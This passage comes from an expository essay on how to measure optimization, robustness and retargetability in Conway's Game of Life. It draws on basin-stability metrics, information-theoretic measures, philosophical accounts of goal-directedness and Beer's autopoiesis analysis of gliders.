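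This method also needs a window. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) measures volume relative to a bounded region of expected disturbances, and *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) weights the starting points by a probability distribution. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) lists as a drawback that basin stability depends on a class of disturbances chosen in advance. An engineer can base this choice on the faults that occur in power grids, but nobody has an equally good reason to prefer one distribution of objects heading for an eater over another.

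Volume also leaves out a basin's shape. In *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, Schultz and colleagues (2016) tested the method on difficult cases, including "riddled" basins, in which points that lead elsewhere lie arbitrarily close to every point of the basin. In *Singular basins in multiscale systems*, Yanchuk, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026) stress that whether a system returns depends on the basin's shape as well as its size.

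*How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) uses two numbers: the share of disturbances from which the system returns, and the size of the smallest disturbance from which it does not. If we measure size by the number of toggled cells, the smallest such disturbance is one cell for both the block and eater 1, regardless of the window's size.

Toom's rule withstands far larger disturbances. On an n by n grid of 0s with opposite edges joined, switching fewer than n cells to 1 leaves at least one row and one column of all 0s, which the rule preserves. This row and column cut the joined grid open into an ordinary rectangle, where the shrinking-triangle argument applies and the 1s disappear. But a full row of n 1s never changes, because each cell in it agrees with its eastern neighbour. The smallest harmful disturbance is therefore n toggles, or 100 on a grid of 100 by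 100.

This number does not grow when we add empty space around a block, so it is more informative than the share of harmless toggles. But it only describes the worst case. It does not distinguish the block from the eater, and Ngo's highly capable AI with an off switch would also score 1 if a single toggle could flip the switch.

### Live cells, rectangles and descriptions

Krakovna and Kumar also consider giving each configuration a size and averaging the sizes over the set. A lone block has four live cells in a rectangle of four cells, and a lone eater 1 has seven in a rectangle of sixteen. The eater's target is therefore larger than the block's whether size means the number of live cells or the area of the rectangle, although both targets specify the state of every cell on the grid.

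A worse defect of averages is that they can make a more permissive target count as smaller. For example, adding the empty grid to the eater's target makes the target easier to reach but lowers its average number of live cells from 7 to 3.5.

These measures don't suit contexts either. A context with one glider has five live cells whether the glider starts ten or a million cells away. In a context with two gliders, the rectangle is larger when they start further apart, but the eater's task stays the same.

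A reader of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* suggested counting the fewest live cells that, placed on an empty grid, would eventually evolve into a given context. For a lone block the count is three, since three of its cells are enough and any two live cells die. For a Garden of Eden the count is the number of its live cells, because nothing evolves into it. The reader noted that the measure doesn't work for infinite contexts.

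Krakovna and Kumar thought that a measure based on complexity might come closer to what they wanted. One candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program for a whole set. The other, Levin complexity, also charges for running time:

```
Levin complexity  =  the smallest value of  length + log₂(running time)
```

The Levin complexity of a set is the smallest value, over all programs that specify the set, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time therefore adds only one bit. For example, a short program can produce the debris of the R-pentomino by running it for 1,103 generations. If each generation takes 10,000 steps to compute, the running time adds about 23 bits to the program's length.

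Both measure how simple a set is, not how small it is. "Every configuration" has an extremely short description, but it is the largest possible target. A target containing just one random fill of a 100 by 100 square usually takes about 10,000 bits to describe. The same is true of contexts. "Gliders on this lane, at least 14 generations apart" is a short description, but an arbitrary list of a thousand such contexts takes a long one, even though the list is a tiny part of that set.

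Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for huge objects but could exceed the difference in complexity between a block and an eater. No algorithm can compute it for every object, whereas an exhaustive search can compute Levin complexity, though very slowly. So description length is more useful as a second requirement, to exclude contrived targets, than as a measure of size.

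### Bits, and variables that do nothing

On a finite grid, we can compare the two sets with a logarithm:

```
score in bits  =  log₂(configurations in the basin / configurations in the target)
```

Each extra bit means that the basin is twice as large relative to the target. The three-by-three Life grid has 512 configurations and gives these scores:

| Target | Size of target | Size of basin | Score |
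|---|---|---|---|
| The empty grid | 1 | 386 | 8.6 bits |
| Every configuration that never changes | 127 | 512 | 2.0 bits |
| One particular four-cell still life | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

These results are reasonable, since the permissive target scores less than the empty grid and the isolated still life scores nothing.

The score still depends on the size of the board. Suppose we count only a block and the configurations that differ from it by one cell and return to it. The count is nine on a 6 by 6 board, which gives 3.2 bits, and 9,973 on a 100 by 100 board, which gives 13.3 bits for the same block.

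A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that the score of any system can be inflated by adding k on/off variables that the rule always resets to 0 after one step. Each configuration in the basin then comes in 2ᵏ versions, while the target, with all the new variables at 0, stays the same size, so the score rises by k bits. Twenty such variables make the basin about a million times larger without making the system better at anything. Distant empty cells in Life are much like these variables, since a lone live cell there dies in one generation.

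One remedy is to divide the size of the basin by the size of the whole space instead of the size of the target. *Permutation order governs basin entropy in critical one-input Boolean networks* (2026) shows that this works for networks in which every node copies or negates one input. Nodes outside the feedback loops multiply the size of every basin by the same factor, so each basin keeps its share of the space. But that share does not measure the size of the target.

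The same work gives a three-node example in which the score comes entirely from an idle variable. Two nodes form a loop, and the third has no effect on where the network ends up. Each basin is twice as large as its attractor, so each attractor scores one bit. If we remove the third node, every remaining state lies on an attractor and all the scores fall to zero.

We could keep the score unchanged by letting the dummy variables take any value in the target, but we would first have to decide which variables are dummies. The reader suggested choosing the simplest space of configurations that describes the system, but expected that the result would still depend on the observer's assumptions and doubted that two observers could always agree, even to within a constant factor.

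### One flipped bit

*Upper bound for the stability of Boolean networks* proves that the size of a basin limits its coherence, the share of single toggles that leave the final attractor unchanged. In a network of N nodes, a basin with b states has a coherence of at most about log₂(b)/N. For example, if a basin consists of all states in which k nodes are free and the rest have fixed values, it has 2ᵏ states, and exactly k of the N possible toggles stay inside it, so its coherence is k/N, which equals log₂(b)/N.

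A basin that covers only 10% of the space can therefore be very robust. With 100 nodes its coherence can reach about 0.97.

For a target with one configuration, the score in bits is an upper limit on the average number of different toggles that a state in the basin can survive. On the three-by-three Life grid, the empty grid's basin scores 8.6 bits, so the limit is 8.6 of the nine toggles. The actual average is about 6.1, which corresponds to the basin's coherence of 0.67. That is lower than the 0.75 we would expect if the basin's 386 states were scattered at random among the 512 possible states.

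An attractor, where a system settles, can be less stable than the basin around it. Bavisetty, Wheeler and Kadelka (2025), in *Attractors are less stable than their basins*, measured the difference in published models of gene regulation. On a stability scale that weights basins of every size equally, basins scored 0.853 and attractors 0.825. For the smallest basins, the attractor tended to be more stable than the basin.

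They also give two three-node networks that cannot be distinguished by basin size. Each has two fixed points, with basins of five and three states, and corresponding basins have the same coherence in both networks. But in one network each fixed point survives only one of the three possible toggles. In the other, the fixed point with the larger basin survives all three, and the one with the smaller basin survives two.

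In simulations of random networks, Bavisetty and colleagues found that the gap between basins and attractors grows almost in step with *bias*, the extent to which update rules favour one output over the other. The 2026 paper on the software package *BoolForge* reports the same association. Bavisetty and colleagues suspect that bias makes attractors cluster together, but have not proved this.

Min, Choi and Laubenbacher (2025), in *Attractor Stability of Boolean networks under noise*, found that attractors are more stable than the sizes of their basins suggest. This is compatible with Bavisetty and colleagues' result because the baselines differ. Bavisetty and colleagues compare an attractor with the other states in its basin, while Min and colleagues compare it with a case where each disturbance resets every node at random, so that the chance of returning equals the basin's share of the state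 space. Min and colleagues also found that, when disturbances flip one node at a time, the chances of moving between attractors predict where a network spends its time better than basin size does.

Neither finding necessarily holds in Life. On the three-by-three grid, the empty state returns to empty after any single toggle, so it is more stable than its basin. Its basin covers only 75% of the state space, but if single cells were toggled occasionally, the grid would eventually become empty and return to empty after every later toggle.

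### Scoring outcomes instead of basins

Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, compares an outcome with all other possible outcomes, so it does not depend on the basin. Suppose someone's favourite configuration of the three-by-three grid is one particular four-cell still life. If the grid is in that configuration, Yudkowsky's measure gives log₂(512) = 9 bits. The configuration's basin score is zero, because no other configuration leads to it.

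People sometimes explain these bits as the number of random tries it would take to match a result, but *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what counts as a random try. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the number mostly reflects the size of the problem space. Another pointed out that climbing a single hill and finding the highest of many peaks get the same score if the best points are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the target, and that how hard it is to find depends on the search method.

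Altair's version for deterministic trajectories measures a change instead of a final state. Let p(x) be the share of configurations ranked at least as high as x, or their total probability if they are not equally likely. Moving from x to y then earns log₂(p(x)/p(y)) bits. Suppose we prefer fewer live cells and start the three-by-three grid with three:

```
generation    live cells    at least as good    bits gained

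0             3             130 of 512
1             9             512 of 512          −2.0
2             0               1 of 512          +9.0
```

The total is 7.0 bits, even though the first step is in the wrong direction. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, Altair's assigns zero bits to a grid that was empty from the start.

### Can any measure meet all the requirements?

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, approached the question from the other end by listing what a measure should do. They assume finitely many outcomes and a utility function u. The distribution p gives the probability of each outcome without optimization, and pₐ gives the probabilities after an action a. Their first six requirements are:

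- *Continuity:* the measure has no sudden jumps as p, pₐ or u changes.
- *Scaling:* multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- *Translation:* adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
- *Zero:* if the action leaves expected utility unchanged, the measure is zero.
- *Strict monotonicity:* an action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
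- *Convex-linearity:* if someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities.

The seventh requirement is informal: the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular it should not merely repeat expected utility.

Their main result concerns the first six. Call two utility functions equivalent if we can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. A measure meets all six requirements if and only if it has this form:

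```
measure  =  expected value of v under pₐ
```

Here v is a utility function equivalent to u. It must have expected value zero under p and depend only on p and the equivalence class of u, and continuously on both.

So the first six requirements are compatible, but any measure that meets them is the expected value of a rescaled utility function, which seems to violate the seventh. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven. It is not a proof, since a cleverly chosen scale might still turn out to be interesting.

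Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, fails continuity, zero and strict monotonicity. In one counterexample, three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has expected utility 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes has expected utility 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned whether strict monotonicity is desirable. Getting away with an armed robbery may earn less than a menial job, but it doesn't obviously take less optimization. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful results.

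MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest giving up convex-linearity, following an idea from Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant would measure optimization by the smallest disturbance to p that gives a result at least as good. They quantify the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

To compare the proposals, suppose there are only two outcomes, reaching the target and missing it. One pattern raises the chance of reaching it from 1/1,024 to 1/2, and another raises it from 1/2 to 1.

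| Measure | From 1/1,024 to 1/2 | From 1/2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability, which meets the first six requirements | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged over outcomes | 5 bits | 1 bit |
| Garrabrant's smallest disturbance | 0.99 bits | infinite |

The infinite score is awkward for Life because Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern robust only if it reaches the target in every context, and any such pattern would score infinity unless the target was already certain without it. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence would give 1 bit instead. All three measures also use the chance of reaching the target without the pattern, which on a Life grid depends on which window we choose and how we fill it.

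## How did other accounts of goal-directedness exclude trivial cases?

Flint deliberately counted a ball rolling in a valley as an optimizing system. Mid-twentieth-century philosophers and scientists who tried to define goal-directed behaviour in physical terms wanted to exclude such cases, but found this surprisingly hard.

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow started this line of work with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They attributed purpose to machines with negative feedback, such as a target-seeking torpedo, in which the remaining distance from a goal controls the machine's next action. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite instead considered the set of surrounding conditions in which a system with a given initial state reaches a given goal. He called this set the "variancy", and he called the behaviour *plastic* if the set has more than one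 member. Krakovna and Kumar's basin, the set of contexts in which a pattern reaches a property, is defined in almost the same way.

A marble in a bowl is plastic in this sense, since it reaches the bottom from many starting positions. It is also *persistent*, meaning that it returns if pushed away. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. One could count the marble as goal-directed, as the Dovetail group accepts attractors. The philosopher Ernest Nagel rejected this option because nearly every process would then be goal-directed, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything.

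### Compensation between independent parts

Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a stricter condition, *directive correlation*, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). For example, an automatic gun that follows an aircraft hits it only if the gun's aim, R, fits the aircraft's position, E. Sommerhoff also required an earlier event, C, that influences both, such as the aircraft's course when the gun's instruments detect it. If C had been different, E and R would both have been different but would still have fitted each other.

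```
earlier      common cause                   C          C'
now          circumstances and response     E, R       E', R'
later        goal                           reached    reached

The mismatched pairs E, R' and E', R do not lead to the goal.
```

The circumstances and the response must also be independent. The gun could have been pointing anywhere while the aircraft was at E, so the match between the gun's aim and the aircraft's position needs an explanation.

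Nagel developed a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). One of his later examples is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. For two variables A and B, his account has these parts:

- The goal state G holds for some pairs of values of A and B.
- A disturbance changes A to A', and G would fail if B stayed the same.
- A compensating change takes B to B', and G holds for A' and B' together.
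- At any one moment, within limits, any value of A could have occurred with any value of B.

Drinking would raise the water content of the animal's blood above 90% if nothing else changed. The kidneys compensate by removing water faster, and the muscles by releasing less. No law of physics requires the kidneys to be working at a particular rate at the moment a particular amount of water enters the blood.

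The last requirement should exclude the marble. When the marble is a small distance x from the bottom, the force pulling it back is about −kx, where k is a constant. A marble two centimetres out can't have the restoring force of one five centimetres out. The disturbance fixes the supposed response at the same instant, so the response does not count as a separate compensating variable. Nagel excluded the pendulum for the same reason.

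Nagel's independence requirement can be met in a deterministic world. Deterministic laws fix later states from earlier ones, while the requirement concerns different variables at the same time. It means that the initial value of one variable doesn't restrict the initial value of another. For example, a cold house can start with its heating on or off, and the laws determine what follows in each case.

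In the Game of Life, any cell can be on or off in generation 0, whatever the states of the others. (Not every configuration is possible in later generations, because some have no predecessor.) Any two groups that share no cells are therefore independent, and the requirement excludes only redundant descriptions, such as treating "the block is whole" and "all four of its cells are on" as two variables.

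Requiring that something else change to compensate for a disturbance excludes more cases. When a block regrows a missing cell, its other three cells stay the same. The only change is that the damage disappears, as when the marble rolls back. Ashby's store of zeros also fails this requirement, because an overwritten digit returns to zero without any other digit changing.

### What the independence condition lets through

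Even the marble may not be excluded. It can have any velocity at any position, so describing it by position and velocity, instead of displacement and force, gives two independent variables. The velocity also changes in a way that brings the marble back.

Bedau raises a different difficulty, that Nagel never makes clear *which* variables must be independent. Bedau tries several readings and finds a problem with each.

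| What must be independent | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | Lets in a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature |
| Two restoring forces | Lets in a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet |
| Two restoring forces that are also coordinated | Excludes the blood example, since kidneys and muscles respond separately to the water content |
| The disturbing and the restoring variables | Excludes most genuine cases, since compensation ties the two together |

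The last problem goes back to Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976). Nagel replied in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977) and its companion lecture that the variables need to be independent only apart from the system's own balancing. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The two are connected because of how the machine is built, not because of a law of nature alone.

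This answers Woodfield, but Bedau points out that it also makes the marble count as goal-directed again. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing balances a push on the marble, so that balance also depended on how the system was built. The problem is clearer in Life, where law and structure are completely separate. The law is B3/S23, and everything else is an arrangement of cells, so every recovery in Life depends partly on structure.

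Robert Van Gulick proposed that the link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau replied with the example of a pendulum hung from a balloon by a rubber band, with an electromagnet under it and the temperature of the rubber controlled by the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The link is then complicated and indirect, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

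Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. A marble in a bowl could be part of an animal's organ of balance, where it would move in the same way but benefit the animal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, instead points out that a salmon can swim towards its home stream even if the stream has dried up, and that behaviour alone often fits several possible goals. Okasha therefore thinks that goal-directed processes form a real kind only if they share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the goal. Otherwise, people may be projecting goals onto processes that remind them of their own behaviour.

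### Does any part of an eater compensate?

When eater 1 absorbs a glider, its corner cell turns off for one generation, and a live cell diagonally below and to the left helps turn it back on. To test for compensation, we can set these two cells by hand, keep the eater's other six cells on in every case, and leave out the three stray cells that remain of the glider at that moment.

| Corner | Cell diagonally below | Result |
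|---|---|---|
| On | Off | The eater doesn't change |
| Off | On | The eater is whole one generation later |
| Off | Off | The eater dies out |
| On | On | The grid is empty nine generations later |

All four combinations are possible starting states, so the two cells are independent. Only the first two leave the eater intact, and the common cause produces exactly those two, the first if no glider comes and the second if one arrives in the right lane. The eater therefore satisfies Sommerhoff's definition, but with only two alternatives, the fewest it allows. A glider one lane over also changes cells near the corner, but those changes don't match each other, and the eater is destroyed.

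The compensating cell lies outside the eater's seven live cells. Of those seven, only the corner changes during the collision, so Nagel's account applies only if the system includes the surrounding cells. The compensation also does not respond to the damage, because the compensating cell turns on in the same generation in which the corner turns off. Both changes depend on a cell to the left of the corner that the collision has just switched on. That cell is one of the four live neighbours that turn the corner off and one of the three that turn the compensating cell on.

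The eater meets a condition about matching changes, but it lacks the kind of feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described, in which the error controls the correction.

### Beer's analysis of the glider

Bedau's proposal requires something that can be better or worse off. He thinks this is true of a plant but not of the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs a steady flow of water to last. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, starts from patterns that look rather like that vortex. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), he began to analyse the glider using Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network going. The standard example is a living cell.

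This approach identifies the disturbances a system can undergo while remaining the same kind of system, without specifying a target. Maturana and Varela call the full set of such interactions the system's *cognitive domain*, even when the system has no nervous system.

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer worked out this set for the glider's immediate surroundings. He counted the off cells that touch the glider's live cells as part of the glider, since it can't continue without them. Apart from rotations and reflections, the glider has two forms, which he called the wedge and the rocket. Each form has four orientations, and each orientation has two mirror images, so there are 16 possible gliders.

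Twenty-four cells surround a glider defined this way, so its immediate surroundings have 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible states. Beer tried every state on each form, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether any of the 16 gliders was present one generation later.

| Form | Surroundings it survives | Share of all surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 72,440 | 0.43% |
| Rocket | 22,496 | 0.13% |

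The survivable disturbances fall into six classes according to the change they cause, four for the wedge and two for the rocket. For the wedge, 8,320 disturbances have no effect on its next state, 21,112 leave it travelling in the same direction but at a different point in its cycle, and 43,008, in two classes, reverse its direction. For the rocket, 15,456 have no effect and 7,040 redirect it.

Beer could also derive the classes from the rule without running any simulations. In one class that reverses the wedge, an off cell of the glider has three live neighbours but must stay off. It therefore needs a fourth live neighbour, and only one outside cell can be that neighbour, so that cell must be on. By similar reasoning, six other outside cells must be off, and another six can form only four patterns. The remaining eleven can each be on or off, which gives 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 disturbances.

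Beer's first test lasted only one generation, which the wedge survived in 72,440 of the surroundings he tried. When he let those surroundings evolve by the ordinary rule, the wedge survived a second generation in only 4,458 of them. It lasted ten generations in 2,241, or about one in 7,500 of all the surroundings he had tried.

With in-flight perturbations, where an experimenter can reset the surroundings in every generation, 208 different sequences of disturbance classes keep a given wedge going for five generations. Only five of these sequences occur with embedded perturbations, where the experimenter sets just the initial surroundings and the rule determines everything after that.

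Redirecting a glider without destroying it takes at least two separate groups of live cells in its surroundings, so one glider can't do this to another on an otherwise empty grid. Enthusiasts have mechanisms that turn gliders, but in every case Beer examined, the mechanism destroyed the glider and made a new one several generations later. In Krakovna and Kumar's example of a glider redirected by a collision, the glider that leaves may therefore be a different one from the glider that arrived.

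### From gliders to blocks and blinkers

Beer has since extended the analysis. In *Bittorio revisited* (2019), he worked out every possible "life" of a glider in sufficiently small Life worlds, including how the glider changes its surroundings in return. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, he explained how glider density changes after a random start by treating the creation, persistence and destruction of gliders separately.

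In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived the glider's limits from a network of 352 processes. Each process is a local application of Life's rule that turns a cell on, turns it off, or leaves it unchanged. They included a second ring of surrounding cells because a moving glider takes over cells whose states depend on that ring. They found that a central glider survives the next generation in about 183 trillion configurations, or roughly one in 786, and does not survive in about 144 quadrillion.

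The approach also applies to patterns that don't move. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that the block, the blinker and the glider all meet Maturana and Varela's two conditions, a closed network of processes and a boundary. He also hinted that every still life, oscillator and spaceship meets them.

*Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) extended the theory to automata in which each cell's next state depends on a larger neighbourhood. In one of these automata, a blinker has two forms and survives three classes of disturbance.

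Requiring self-maintenance excludes the marble in the bowl, since neither the marble nor the bowl continually makes itself. But it excludes very little in Life, where the rule recalculates every cell in every generation and so keeps producing any pattern that lasts. In a newsletter exchange in The Observer, Conor Doherty resisted calling the block autopoietic because it has nothing like a metabolism and is "More like a rock." The block does differ from a glider, since the block's live cells stay on while a glider depends on cells turning on and off, but both meet the two conditions as Beer applies them.

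### Reaching a target or continuing to exist

In the notation used for Krakovna and Kumar's definition, the two kinds of success look like this:

```
reaching a target         stepⁿ(c(p)) is in P    for some n
continuing to exist       stepⁿ(c(p)) is in V    for every n
```

Here V is the set of configurations that contain the pattern in any of its permitted forms and positions. The configuration must be in V, and each glider must also grow out of the one before it. Otherwise, a glider could die just as an unrelated one appeared elsewhere, and the configuration would still be in V.

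The two standards often disagree:

| Case | Reaches the target? | Continues to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A wedge survives but reverses direction | No, if the target is its old path | Yes |
| Eater 1 absorbs a glider | Yes | No, on a strict view |
| A reaction destroys a block and later leaves another in its place | Yes | No |

Beer and colleagues take the strict view in the second row for the glider, which they count as dead if anything disrupts its organization at all. They acknowledge that this is partly the observer's choice, and that a more lenient rule could allow a pattern to rebuild itself immediately after a disruption. Eater 1 might pass that rule, although its survival would depend on debris from the glider. Krakovna and Kumar can ignore this question because their definition depends only on whether the eater ends up alone on the grid.

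Whether a system survives on its way to an attractor also matters outside the Game of Life. In *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025) criticize models that use only the attractor a cell approaches to judge whether it lives. Some routes to a healthy attractor may pass through states the cell can't survive. The cell then dies on the way, even though the equations would take it to the attractor if they had no added condition for death. Moderate DNA damage, for instance, is sometimes recoverable and sometimes fatal. An ordinary basin of attraction would include both kinds of starting state, so McShaffrey and colleagues divide it into states from which the cell survives and states from which it dies.

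One weakness of survival as a standard is that it is all or nothing. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of cognition, argued that autopoiesis alone can't explain why one surviving state is better than another, and that an organism must also regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* answers that a glider's state already affects what it can survive next, since its wedge form withstands more than three times as many surroundings as its rocket form. But an undisturbed glider alternates between the two forms whatever its surroundings, so it spends half its time in the more fragile one.

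## What would a more convincing optimizer in the Game of Life have to do?

Eater 1 can absorb gliders on one lane, and eater 2 can absorb them on four. A pattern that withstood a glider from any direction would be a much better example of robustness, and enthusiasts have been looking for one for decades.

### Absorbing any single glider

In 1992 Allan Wechsler asked whether a finite stable pattern could defend itself against any single glider. LifeWiki's *Problem*, a list of solved and unsolved questions about Life, still described this one as open in September 2026. In LifeWiki's version, the glider comes from infinitely far away, from any direction and on any lane that hits the pattern. The pattern must destroy the glider and then continue as it would have without the glider.

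Cunningham sketched a design in his comment on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. A wall around the pattern falls apart when a glider hits it, and the collapse sets off construction machinery inside, which rebuilds the wall. The collapse is the hard part to design, because it must not send out any gliders and must leave the same debris wherever the glider struck, so that the machinery can always follow the same recipe. A ring of such patterns could protect anything inside it from any single glider. But Cunningham expected the repair to be so slow that two gliders a million generations apart would defeat it.

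In the ConwayLife forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* (2025), by LuveelVoom, dvgrn, CARuler and others, Jormungant posted part of a similar design. It is a wall made of a long row of small pieces that burns away like a fuse when a glider hits it. If the number of pieces is odd, the burning wall always sends out a glider on exactly one side, which can serve as an alarm. Nobody in the thread supplied the rest, a stable circuit that would receive the alarm, clear away what is left and rebuild the wall. Four finished walls in a square would stop any glider except at the corners, so Jormungant called the design a near miss. Highway robbers can already guard a wide range of lanes, but the space they need grows with the range.

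In 1972 Conway asked for something stronger, a bounded pattern whose central cell never changes state, whatever surrounds the pattern. This is his Immovable Object Problem, which LifeWiki also lists as open. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, C would contain every context.

An immovable object would be very robust but a weak optimizer, because it would only have to keep one cell unchanged, like a bottle cap that nothing could remove. A pattern that could withstand any single glider would come closer to what Flint has in mind, because it would bring many different starting configurations to the same outcome.

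### Recovering from any toggled cell

Neither kind of protection would help if someone toggled a cell of the machinery. Cunningham wrote in 2021 that nobody knew whether any pattern recovers from every possible single toggle. LifeWiki's list doesn't include this question, either as solved or as open.

A more convincing optimizer would need live cells, since the empty grid passes trivially. Adding repair machinery to a pattern also adds cells that could be toggled, so the machinery must be able to repair itself too. For example, if a circuit rebuilds a wall, toggling one cell in the circuit might leave the wall intact but the circuit unable to rebuild it.

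Cunningham thought relying on copies was more promising than protecting a single machine. Each machine would clear the area around itself and build more machines there, with walls of random ash between them, so that an explosion in one would not spread to the others. If a machine met something it could not handle, it would explode, ideally destroying the obstacle too, and one of its neighbours would replace it. To keep the colony from spreading forever, each machine could track its position relative to the first and stop copying itself beyond a certain distance.

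### Moving through debris

Krakovna and Kumar's hypothetical mobile eater would move around and search for other patterns to consume. Like Cunningham's machines, it would need to clear debris without being destroyed by it. Some enthusiasts have tried to find out whether this is possible.

In the ConwayLife forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, itaibn describes firing gliders into a strip of settled random debris. Gliders 200 or 1,000 generations apart seemed to clear a path, in some runs for 10,000 cells, while gliders 30 or 100 generations apart seemed not to. At 200 generations apart, it took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 generations, to lengthen the path by one diagonal cell, which is a thousand times slower than a glider moves through empty space. The results varied a great deal between runs, and itaibn did no statistical tests.

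Clearing a wider path was harder. Alternating between two neighbouring lanes looked promising at first but failed in later experiments. Debris can also stop the gliders altogether. An eater in the right position in the path absorbs every glider that arrives.

The thread also discusses how a machine could detect what lies ahead. A glider fired down a path occasionally causes another to come back, and the delay gives the distance to the first obstacle. If no glider returns after many attempts, an eater or something similar is probably blocking the way. Another participant proposed a more thorough check before building a copy. The parent machine would set off a small reaction beside each location that must be empty, and in empty space this reaction would return a glider. If the glider did not return on time, the machine would resume clearing. But the same participant pointed out that some arrangements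 of debris would send back a false signal, so the machine would start building in an area that was not clear.

The participant argued that a method like this only has to fail less than half the time, so that the number of machines grows on average. Suppose each attempt turns one working machine into two with probability q, where q is at least 1/2, and otherwise destroys it. The chance that a single machine's line eventually dies out is then (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.6, numbers grow by 20% per round on average, but a line started by one machine dies out two times out of three. If ten machines start far enough apart to fail independently, all their lines die out only about 1.7% of the time.

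Krakovna and Kumar's definition requires success in every context in a set, so it would not count such a colony as robust within a set of random contexts. To include the colony, the definition would have to require success in only most contexts, which means assigning weights to them.

The technology for clearing random ash is unfinished. Dave Greene, who cowrote the textbook on Life, commented around the end of 2021 that a workable method was not yet proven but looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. Enthusiasts were still searching for groups of spaceships that clear ash in the summer of 2026, according to a post in the thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* (2026), by NNlk05, dbell and others.

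### Changing the target

Robustness does not distinguish a machine with a goal from Toom's rule, which withstands endless errors but can hardly be redirected. Krakovna and Kumar therefore also define Flint's retargetability, which is how easily a small change gives a system a different target. Let G be a set of properties that serve as the possible goals.

```
p is retargetable for G if there is a set of contexts C such that,
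for every property Pᵢ in G, some pattern pᵢ

   differs from p by a "small" change, and
   is robust for Pᵢ within C
```

A pattern is more retargetable if G and C are larger and the changes are smaller. The size of a change could be the number of cells it affects, the area they cover, or the length of its shortest description.

In the first example, p is a glider gun at the centre of the grid, and each of the four goals is to have a glider in a different quadrant. Rotating the gun changes which quadrant it fires into. C contains still lifes that are clear of the gun and its line of fire in all four orientations. The rotation is a small change only if we measure it by the length of its description, since "turn it by 90 degrees" is short but affects most of the gun's cells.

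The second example is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple kind of general-purpose computer, and computes some function f. For each input x, the goal is to have f(x) on the output tape. Writing a new x on the input tape changes the goal, and this change is small by all three measures. C again contains only still lifes that don't touch the machine.

The definition also covers very simple patterns. Let p be a block, let C contain only the empty grid, and let the goals be a boat, a beehive and an empty grid. Adding one live cell in the right place turns the block into any of these, so the block is retargetable for all three goals by the smallest possible change. To exclude the block, we would need to set a minimum for C, which the two official examples might not meet, because none of their contexts interferes with the gun or the machine. A convincing example would have to be easy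 to redirect and still reach its current target when something on the grid gets in the way.

### Does retargetability conflict with robustness?

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that this combination may be hard to achieve. If a small change can redirect a pattern, something in the context may make that change and send the pattern toward the wrong target. Their Turing machine, for example, is not robust to contexts that change its input. They list the extent of the trade-off among their open questions.

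Without further assumptions, robustness and retargetability do not conflict. The Turing machine with its original input is robust for its original output within the same set of still lifes for which it is retargetable.

The suspicion becomes a theorem if we assume that a context in C really does make the change. Let q be the redirected version of p, and let its target Q have no configurations in common with P. Suppose that for some contexts c and c' in C and some generation n,

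```
stepⁿ(c(p)) = c'(q)
```

The run that starts with p in context c later reaches the state we would get by putting q into context c', and from then on it is identical to the run that starts from that state. If q fixes Q in c', the run from c(p) also ends up in Q for good, so it can't end up in P for good. Therefore p does not fix P within C.

This proof uses the stronger sense of success, in which a run has to stay in the target. If reaching the target once were enough, we would also have to show that the run doesn't pass through P before or after the redirection.

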